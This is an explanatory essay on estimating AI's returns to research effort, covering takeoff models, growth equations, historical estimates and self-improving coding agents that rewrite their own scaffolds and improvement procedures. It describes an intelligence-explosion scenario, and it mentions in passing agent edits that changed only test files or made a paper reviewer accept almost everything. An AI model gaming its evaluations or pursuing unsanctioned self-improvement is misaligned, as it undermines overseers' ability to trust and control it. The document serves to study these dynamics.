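# Estimating returns to research effort from agent self-improvement experiments

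## What takeoff models mean by returns to research effort

Returns to research effort, written r, measure how much a technology improves as research on it accumulates. For AI software, r is the number of times the software doubles in quality when total research on it doubles once. Economists have applied the same measure to crop yields, medicine and computer hardware. It matters for AI because takeoff models use it to calculate how fast AI improves once AI systems do much or all of AI research. In the simplest of these models, research by AI speeds itself up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one.

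Estimates of r from the history of software are rough and fall on both sides of one, so another kind of evidence would help. Experiments with self-improving agents might provide it, if r can be estimated from a record of an agent's progress. A self-improving agent is a program, built around a language model, that edits its own code, prompts and tools and tests each edit on a set of benchmark tasks. The language model itself usually stays the same.

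### The feedback loop

AI developers get better systems by using more computing hardware or by improving the software. Software includes the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. The software level, written A, is how much AI systems achieve with a given amount of hardware. A common measure of A is how much the training needed to reach a fixed result has fallen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by this measure.

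When AI systems do the research themselves, a rise in A also enlarges the research workforce, because the same chips now run more AI researchers, or better ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how this larger workforce then produces better AI, which expands the workforce again, and says that limits on computing power and data could slow this loop. If the loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

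Software gets harder to improve as it advances, which works against the loop. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling in efficiency takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. The first doubling took two months, but the second takes two researchers three months, and the third takes four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

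If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes three papers. Two researchers finish those in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes less than five weeks. The intervals shrink so fast that even infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, because the workforce also doubles each time.

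### The law of motion

Takeoff models usually state this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to a prediction common in growth theory at the time, that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. The number of researchers in rich countries had risen enormously over the twentieth century and growth had stayed roughly steady. A simplified form of the equation, leaving out a constant that only sets the units, is:

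dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast the software level rises. R is the research input at a given moment, which consists of the human or AI labor and the computing power for experiments that go into improving software.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. The gain is usually somewhat smaller because teams duplicate each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 50% faster.

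The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. Dividing the equation by A makes this easier to see, since the left side then becomes the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β were zero, a constant research team would produce the same percentage improvement every year. If β is one, the same team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

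The ratio r follows in one step. Suppose software improves at a steady percentage rate. Then R^λ / A^β must stay constant, so the top and the bottom must grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

If research input grows by 20 percent a year and the software level by 30 percent, both steadily, r is about 1.5 (slightly less with annual compounding). Each doubling of research input goes with r doublings of the software level. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) derive this in *Estimating Idea Production* and call dividing the growth rates the naive method. The method is exact only when both quantities grow exponentially.

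### Why the input is cumulative

The research input in r is all the research done so far, and using one year's research instead is an easy mistake. If a team of ten works on a program for ten years without hiring anyone, its annual input never doubles, yet the program ends up much better. Dividing software doublings by doublings of annual input would then give infinite returns.

Solving the equation shows what the right quantity is. Erdil and colleagues separate the variables and integrate, and with λ equal to one the result is:

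A^β now = A^β at the start + β × (all research done since the start)

So A^β works as a running total of research, including a starting stock of research already embodied in the software when the counting begins. When this total doubles, A doubles 1/β times, which equals r when λ is one.

Suppose a field has accumulated 100 researcher-years, employs ten people, and has an r of 1.2. Next year's work raises the total to 110, and software improves by about 12 percent. If the field doubles its staff to twenty for that year, the total reaches 120 and software improves by about 24 percent. That is far less than 1.2 doublings, which would take another 100 researcher-years, or ten years for the original team and five for the larger one.

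When λ is below one, the running total must add up R^λ instead of R, to discount each period's research for duplication. If research input grows exponentially, as it has in AI, the discounted total rises by λ doublings for every doubling of the raw total, and the ratio is again λ/β. If research input grows in some other way, the ratio measured against the raw total can differ from r.

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, defend the assumption that software follows a law of this shape. They reason that researchers find the easier ideas first and that each idea improves the software by some proportion. They also point to transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades, though they acknowledge that production is not research. They seem right to describe the formula as more plausible than the main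 alternatives, but also as one of the places where a mistake could overturn their whole analysis.

### The threshold at one

So far R could be anything. The threshold appears when AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Research input is then the hardware multiplied by what the software gets out of it, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R in the growth-rate equation gives, apart from a constant:

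growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Each time the software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to r being larger than one. It stays constant if the two are equal and falls if λ is smaller. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) writes the net exponent, λ − β, as β(r − 1). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls rising growth "foom" and falling growth "fizzle", and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the same threshold.

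Software's doubling time varies inversely with its growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Since β = λ/r, this factor equals 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which simplifies to 2^(1/r − 1) when λ = 1. The factor is 0.89 at r = 1.2, so each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last, and 1.35 at r = 0.7, so each takes about 35 percent longer.

The table applies the formula to a case where the first doubling takes 30 days. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

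| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Days until ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | about 1,605 |
| 1.0 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | about 188 |
| 3.0 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | about 80 |

Even the row for r = 0.7 shows a thirtyfold improvement in about ten months, so progress that eventually fizzles out can be very fast at first. An observer would also have trouble telling r = 1.0 from r = 1.2 during the first few doublings, although the two rows eventually diverge considerably.

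These figures assume that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that experiments need no hardware of their own. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden drop both assumptions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They replace λ with a smaller number, with a median of 0.3, that accounts for both duplication and the share of progress that comes from labor rather than experiments, and they adjust r to match. At an adjusted r of 1.2, each doubling then takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, and at 0.7 about 9 percent more. Progress still speeds up when r is above one and slows down when it is below one, but how sharply it does so depends on both r and the number that replaces λ.

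The threshold for r is one only if doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips. Much of the available data instead measures training efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard. Davidson and Houlden at Forethought estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the computing power needed to run a system by a factor of two to four. At the low end of that range, A has to quadruple before labor doubles, so an r measured on training efficiency would have to exceed two. But more efficient training also produces more capable systems. Counting that, they guess that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of labor, which would lower the threshold to one half. An r of 1.2 could therefore be well above or well below the threshold, depending on what A measures.

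Epoch AI raises a different worry, that the simple model treats thinking as the only input to research. If progress also depends on large experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they need, then R rises more slowly than A and the model overstates how easily an explosion could happen.

### Acceleration, automation and infinity

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". "Unquestionably" is too strong. If a machine does all of AI research, it follows only that R = cA, where c stands for the hardware. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues make this correction, and they distinguish AI's ability to do the research from an acceleration that sustains itself without growth in outside inputs, and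 both from an explosion in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

Full automation can suddenly make research faster by adding many more researchers. Davidson and Houlden at Forethought estimate that software progress would initially be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This initial speed-up has no bearing on r. If r is below one, progress slows after the initial speed-up.

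Progress can also accelerate without full automation. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that AI can do keeps rising but never reaches 100 percent, so some tasks always need people. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI labor on the other tasks grows fast enough. This is useful for measurement now, because researchers can observe the speed of automation before automation is complete.

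In the row for r = 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, so an endless series of them adds up to about 275 days. The equation therefore gives an infinite software level at that point, which obviously will not happen. In Tadepalli's model, too, the condition for lasting acceleration is the same as the condition for reaching infinity in finite time. The two conditions match because of how these models define their curves. Software could accelerate forever and still have a finite level on every date if, for example, its growth rate rose only with the logarithm of A.

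Real software must also have a limit, since no program could do expert research on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden account for this by lowering r a little with every doubling of software, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 in their model, it falls below one after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings. Progress accelerates until then and slows down afterward. How much software improves in each phase depends on how far away the ceiling is, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. A value of r above one therefore applies only at a particular time, and the acceleration it implies may be brief.

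### The attraction of agent experiments

Calculating r from historical data requires knowing how much research went into a technology and how much the technology improved as a result. Both are often hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues recall that the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb wanted to include the price of artificial light in their study of research productivity but had to leave it out. They had excellent price data, but they did not know how to construct a series covering all the research behind cheaper light, which included work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Research on AI software is hard to measure for the same reason, and also because companies do not disclose most of their research spending.

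A self-improvement run seems to avoid these problems. An agent edits its scaffold, a benchmark scores the edit, and the computer running the experiment can log both the output (the score) and the input (the time and money the edit took). The researcher is also an AI system, so the experiment appears to show AI improving AI, which is what takeoff models describe, whereas historical estimates have to assume that machine research will yield the same returns as human research. Cunningham and colleagues want data of this kind. Their list of what they would most like to know about AI research includes how autonomous AI systems perform on real problems in training language models, and what returns developers get from spending on agents, on people, and on both together.

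Dividing the doublings of the score by the doublings of total research effort does not generally give r, even if the score is a perfect measure of software and all past research is counted. An agent that works at a constant pace adds the same amount of research every hour, and the equation then gives 1/β doublings of software for each doubling of the total. This equals r only if λ is one. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, the calculation gives 1.33, while r is 0.8.

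## Estimates from the history of AI research

Researchers usually estimate r by fitting the law of motion to historical records of software progress and research input. The central estimates range from about 0.8 to 3.5. Most would fall below one if a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research as much as some economists expect. An estimate from self-improving agents would have to be more reliable than these.

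### Computer chess

The best record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues measured its software level by its Elo rating, a scale that predicts how often one player will beat another. Doubling the computing power raises the rating by about 99 points, so they counted a 99-point gain from a new version as one doubling of the software level. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers test proposed changes.

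They then added random noise to the law of motion and searched for the parameter values that made the actual record most likely. The noise had to include occasional large jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. The best fit has λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. So r is probably below one for chess, but a value slightly above one would also fit the data. Using 1/β instead of r would have given 2.1.

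Dividing the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55 percent) by that of the number of tests (23 percent) gives an even higher estimate of 2.4. But this method requires steady growth, which Stockfish had apparently not reached. If r is 0.825, tests growing at 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent, so Stockfish's progress would eventually have slowed.

Even here, cause and effect are uncertain. A model in which testing influences progress fits significantly better than one in which it doesn't (p = 0.004). But developers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Correcting for this would require something that affected progress only by changing the number of tests, and Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable example.

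Most other records are less informative because research and output rose together. In data on the productivity of the US economy, the two have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data constrain the separate values of λ and β only about as well as three independent observations would. The ratio r is easier to estimate and is about 0.25, provided that λ is positive, but the data can't rule out that the research being counted had no effect on productivity.

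### Fields with a single growth rate

Fitting the law of motion requires at least four measurements of the software level, and more if the data are noisy. For most kinds of software, researchers have only an average growth rate over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate r for four such fields. They started with a prior that had a median of 1 and 90 percent of its probability between 0.03 and 37.5, then updated it on the one growth rate available for each field. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications.

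| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth rates divided | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are very close to the simple ratios of growth rates, partly because the starting assumptions treat steady exponential growth in both software and research as the typical case. The estimates therefore add little to the simple ratios beyond error bars. In chess, the simple ratio was wrong by a factor of three, and with only one observation per field, nobody can check whether the ratios for computer vision and reinforcement learning are similarly wrong.

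Some of the growth rates also rest on weak evidence. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is based on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess estimate because its data are the best. It regards that estimate as weak evidence against a software explosion, but still finds an r above one very plausible for software. Eth and Davidson at Forethought put more weight on computer vision, because it is closer to frontier AI, and think r is probably above one. Computer vision does seem more relevant, but its estimate doesn't justify much confidence about whether r is above or below one.

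### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden at Forethought also start from the figure for computer vision, rounded to 1.4. They then adjust it five times to get the r that would apply when AI takes over AI research on fixed hardware.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds improve systems after training | 4 |
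| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

For the first step, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so the estimate uses 2. The second and third steps are mostly judgment. The fourth multiplies by 9/16, based on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the required level of performance constant, found that it doubled every 16. The last step applies the model's steady decline in r to the years before full automation, assuming that the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away and that software covers three of them by 2030.

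Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58 percent chance that r is above one. The median depends heavily on the guesses. It would be about 0.6 without the first adjustment and about 0.8 without the second.

Some readers complained online that the formal modeling makes the forecast look better supported than it is. Their complaint was mainly about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, but it applies to r as well. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. He agreed that readers could easily overestimate the evidence, and removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts. The paper calls itself a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warns of "massive uncertainties" in every parameter. Listing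 the steps does at least show where the guesses are, and the wide range reflects the evidence better than the median does.

### Frontier companies since 2022

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated research effort from the resources an AI company uses for research rather than from paper counts. They compared growth in OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the growth of software efficiency in language models.

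To combine staff and computing power into one research input, they used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

R = (labor)^(1−s) × (compute)^s

The exponent s is the elasticity of research input with respect to compute, so one percent more compute raises R by s percent. In a competitive market, s should equal the share of research spending that goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75 and use 0.67.

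They express growth in logarithmic units, in which a rate of 1.1 a year means multiplying by e^1.1, or about three. Compute grew at 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7), staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3) and software efficiency at 1.1. If software is growing steadily, then:

growth of R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

This is too close to one to be informative. Epoch AI's newer *Our latest work* (November 2026) estimates that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. With the other inputs unchanged, r is 1.08 for threefold growth and 0.91 for fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues, and Tadepalli, have since published their own calibrations.

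### The adjustment for experiment compute

In a software intelligence explosion hardware is fixed, so only labor grows. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises R by only 0.33 doublings. The condition for acceleration becomes:

(1 − s) × r > 1

With Ho and Whitfill's figures, the left side is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. It would be 0.40 at the low end of their range for s and 0.23 at the high end. For it to reach one with s at 0.67, software efficiency would have had to grow about 33-fold a year instead of threefold. The same adjustment also brings the central value of each of their estimates from paper counts below one, including one for language models that was higher than the one for computer vision.

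Davidson and Houlden at Forethought make a much smaller adjustment for the same problem, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of the best current models. Those runs grow with the hardware, so companies can't run many more such experiments than before. If so, past progress depended less on growth in compute, and holding hardware constant would reduce it less.

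This argument greatly changes the result of Ho and Whitfill's formula. If the number of experiments that matter did not grow at all, the 1.3 in the formula becomes zero. R then grows at 0.33 × 0.85, or 0.28, which makes r about 3.9 and the adjusted figure about 1.3. So the same data imply a rapid slowdown if the relevant input is total compute, but an acceleration if it is the number of frontier-sized experiments. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since small experiments are surely worth something.

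Compute could also limit progress more than the Cobb-Douglas formula allows, because in that formula enough extra labor can always make up for a lack of compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a more general formula, in which a parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where ρ is zero, and substitution gets harder as ρ becomes more negative. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The speed of progress would eventually reach this cap however high r was. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of ρ.

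### Which way the errors push r

Paper counts can make the estimate of r too high or too low. They leave out compute and researchers at companies that publish little. If those grew faster than the number of authors, the true input grew faster than the measured one, and the estimate is too high. When a field is new, a narrow count of its researchers starts near zero and so grows very fast, which makes the estimate too low, as Erdil and colleagues point out. The estimate is also too low if the newcomers were on average less productive than the pioneers.

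Figures from a single company leave out ideas from elsewhere. OpenAI benefits from academic research, and language models use techniques first developed for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies. If so, including academia would lower the growth of research input and raise r. For example, if total input grew at 0.9 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.22 instead of 0.96.

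An average growth rate doesn't show whether software progress was speeding up or slowing down. In a young field that is still making easy gains, using the average tends to make the estimate of r too high, as it did for chess. If progress has recently accelerated, the average understates current progress and the estimate of r is too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have caused such an acceleration.

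The average is also uncertain. Eth and Davidson at Forethought cite an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho and Whitfill's formula turns that interval alone into r values from 0.5 to 1.4, before any adjustment for fixed compute. Training efficiency also omits most gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds, so r is too low as a measure of all software progress.

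The last weakness is extrapolation. Economists developed the law of motion for whole economies, where research input grows by a few percent a year. Davidson and Houlden apply it to AI systems that replace each human researcher with 30 copies working 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor. At the rate OpenAI was hiring, that increase would take eight years. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. So the law probably overstates progress for very large and sudden increases in labor, and an r estimated from ordinary growth would be too high. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much additional researchers can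 contribute, but it is harder to estimate.

Historical data also mostly show the effect of adding more researchers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. The historical r is too low if greater intelligence helps research more than greater numbers do. It could be too high if the output that matters is intelligence itself, which may have grown more slowly than training efficiency. Ho and Whitfill do not conclude which effect is larger, and they recommend new experiments over further analysis of existing data.

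## What a self-improving agent run does and what it records

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a system built on a language model, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on a benchmark instead. The paper also reports results for a version in which the agent making the edits never improves. The difference in results between the two versions is the closest these experiments come to measuring the feedback that takeoff models assume.

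### One iteration

The run starts with a simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them entirely. This agent is the first entry in an archive that later holds every working agent the run has produced.

Each iteration begins by drawing a parent from the archive at random, with these weights:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

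An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27, so the run is almost three times as likely to pick it. This keeps the search from focusing only on the highest-scoring agent.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the log of a task the parent failed, along with the results of the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes its child.

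The child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that passes attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. The run discards children that no longer work and adds the others to the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

Only the scaffold changes during the run. The language models' weights, the rules for choosing parents, the instructions to o1 and the benchmark all stay fixed. The logs contain the code of every edit, the prompts, the family tree of agents and the test results.

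On Polyglot, one of the two benchmarks, the agent that makes the edits and the agent that is scored share a scaffold but use different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes all the edits, and o3-mini solves the tasks. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a system from the same period, uses the same agent for both jobs.

### Results after 80 iterations

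SWE-bench consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, which the agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. On 200 of these tasks, the starting agent solved 20.0 percent and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0 percent. The best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks.

Polyglot consists of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 exercises used during the run, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The full-set figure is fairer because the winning agent was chosen by its score on the 50. Three runs averaged 40.7 percent on the smaller set, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result seems repeatable.

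The successful edits were fairly ordinary software engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines and replace single passages instead of overwriting whole files. It also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best. It tried again if an attempt changed only test files.

How much these edits raise the score depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench scaffold with two other models. The score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with o3-mini. The best Polyglot scaffold, which the run had tested with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Each of these Polyglot gains amounts to about three exercises out of 225, though Zhang and colleagues present them as evidence that the improvements generalize. A scaffold's software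 level therefore depends on what it is run with, and any estimate of r from such a run applies to one combination of scaffold, model and benchmark.

### The run with a fixed improver

In the comparison run, the starting agent makes every edit, including edits to the improved agents in the archive. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent and one that keeps only the latest working agent.

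| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) | Children that can still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always picks the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The fixed improver gained 19 points on SWE-bench and the full system gained 30, so almost two thirds of the gain required no feedback. The share was similar on Polyglot, at 14 of 24 points. If the comparison is fair, feedback accounts for the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The fixed improver made most of its progress early, while the full system kept finding better agents.

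The full system also produced more working agents, about 41 from 80 attempts compared with about 26 from 80 for the fixed improver. Part of the feedback may therefore be that improved agents break the code less often, which gives the run more chances at a high score. But the version that edits itself and keeps only the latest agent had no higher a share of working agents than the fixed improver, so self-editing seems to have helped only in combination with an archive.

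The gap is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so we don't know how much the fixed improver's result varies. The gap on Polyglot is also only five exercises. Both versions ran for the same number of iterations, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, against $10,000 for the fixed improver. Spending another $12,000 on the fixed improver might have closed some of the gap, although its progress had already slowed.

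The experiment may also understate feedback, because only the agent that carries out a change can improve. In both versions, o1 decides what to change, using the same instructions, and deciding what to work on may be a large part of research.

Even a precise measurement of the gap between the self-improving run and the fixed-improver run would not by itself show whether r is above one. With a fixed improver, research input is constant, so software's growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), compared with A^(λ−β) in the self-improving run. The self-improving run therefore makes more progress whenever λ is positive, whatever the value of r.

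Suppose λ is one and both runs last long enough that the software would triple if it kept improving at its initial speed. If r is 0.7, the fixed improver makes the software 2.6 times as good, and the self-improver makes it 4.2 times as good. If r is 1.2, the figures are 3.2 for the fixed improver and 11.4 for the self-improver. The self-improver is well ahead in both cases, even though its growth rate is falling when r is 0.7.

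This comparison is more useful than the headline result because the two curves together could in principle give r. How quickly the fixed improver slows down depends only on β, and the difference between the curves then gives λ. Estimating r this way would require converting scores into doublings of software, and much smoother curves than a single run produces. It would also require that doubling the measured software level doubles the agent's research ability.

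### Benchmark scores and descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents, because editing an agent is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by checking how well each agent's score in a finished run predicted the highest score among its descendants.

The scores that SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use to choose parents were poor predictors of how good an agent's best descendant would be. The correlation was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot for SICA's scores, and 0.29 and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A correlation of 0.4 means that the score accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in how good the best descendant is.

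Wang and colleagues got better predictions by pooling the test results of an agent and its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. To avoid circularity, they left out the branch containing the best descendant. The correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.63 when they gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

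Some of the mismatch is probably noise. An agent's score on a few dozen tasks is an imprecise measure of its ability, which lowers any correlation, and an agent with many descendants is more likely to have an exceptional one by luck. Coding skill and skill at improving agents may therefore be more alike than the low correlations suggest. But the recorded score is still a weak guide to skill at improving agents, which is the research input in the law of motion.

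The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the pooled results to choose which agent to edit next. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop an unpromising agent early. In a comparison of three methods on 60 SWE-bench tasks, all started from the same agent, which solved 40.0 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent after 800 task attempts, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0 percent for SICA, which ran into repeated errors before using up its budget. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it used 517 CPU-hours instead of 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, its score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent over 8,000 attempts.

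### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into a proposal, and the agent can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments.

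On Polyglot this made little difference. The median score over five runs rose from 14.0 to 34.0 percent on the 50 exercises, about the same as for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Two other tasks gave more informative results. One was predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and the other was designing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues again included a fixed improver and this time ran every version five times. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

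| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |

Both gaps are statistically significant, so they are better evidence for a feedback effect than the earlier experiment. But the size of the gap in paper review is misleading. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, while guessing between the two options should get about half of them right. The fixed improver usually failed to solve this formatting problem within 100 iterations. In the robot task, where the result is easier to interpret, the fixed improver achieved roughly half of the full system's gain.

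The same experiments also directly measure how well a meta agent improves other agents, using a metric called improvement@50. The meta agent gets 50 iterations to produce better task agents but can't change itself. Its score is the gain in test score from the agent it started with to the best one it produces. Zhang and colleagues measured this on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original meta agent scored 0.0, with an interval of 0.0 to 0.130. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards scored 0.630.

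They then tested the two parts separately. The evolved meta agent alone scored 0.620, while the evolved task agent, paired with the original meta agent, scored 0.100. So the runs had produced a general skill at improving agents, which carried over to a subject not used in those runs. Much of this skill seems to come from better record-keeping. The evolved programs included code for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing notes, one of which recorded that an earlier edit had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything.

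Improvement@50 is a closer measure of research input than any benchmark score, because it measures what an improver achieves with a given amount of work. But it still doesn't provide a usable ratio, because the starting score on the grading task was again zero due to formatting, which makes dividing the new score by the old one meaningless. Some unknown part of the 0.630 also comes only from producing readable answers.

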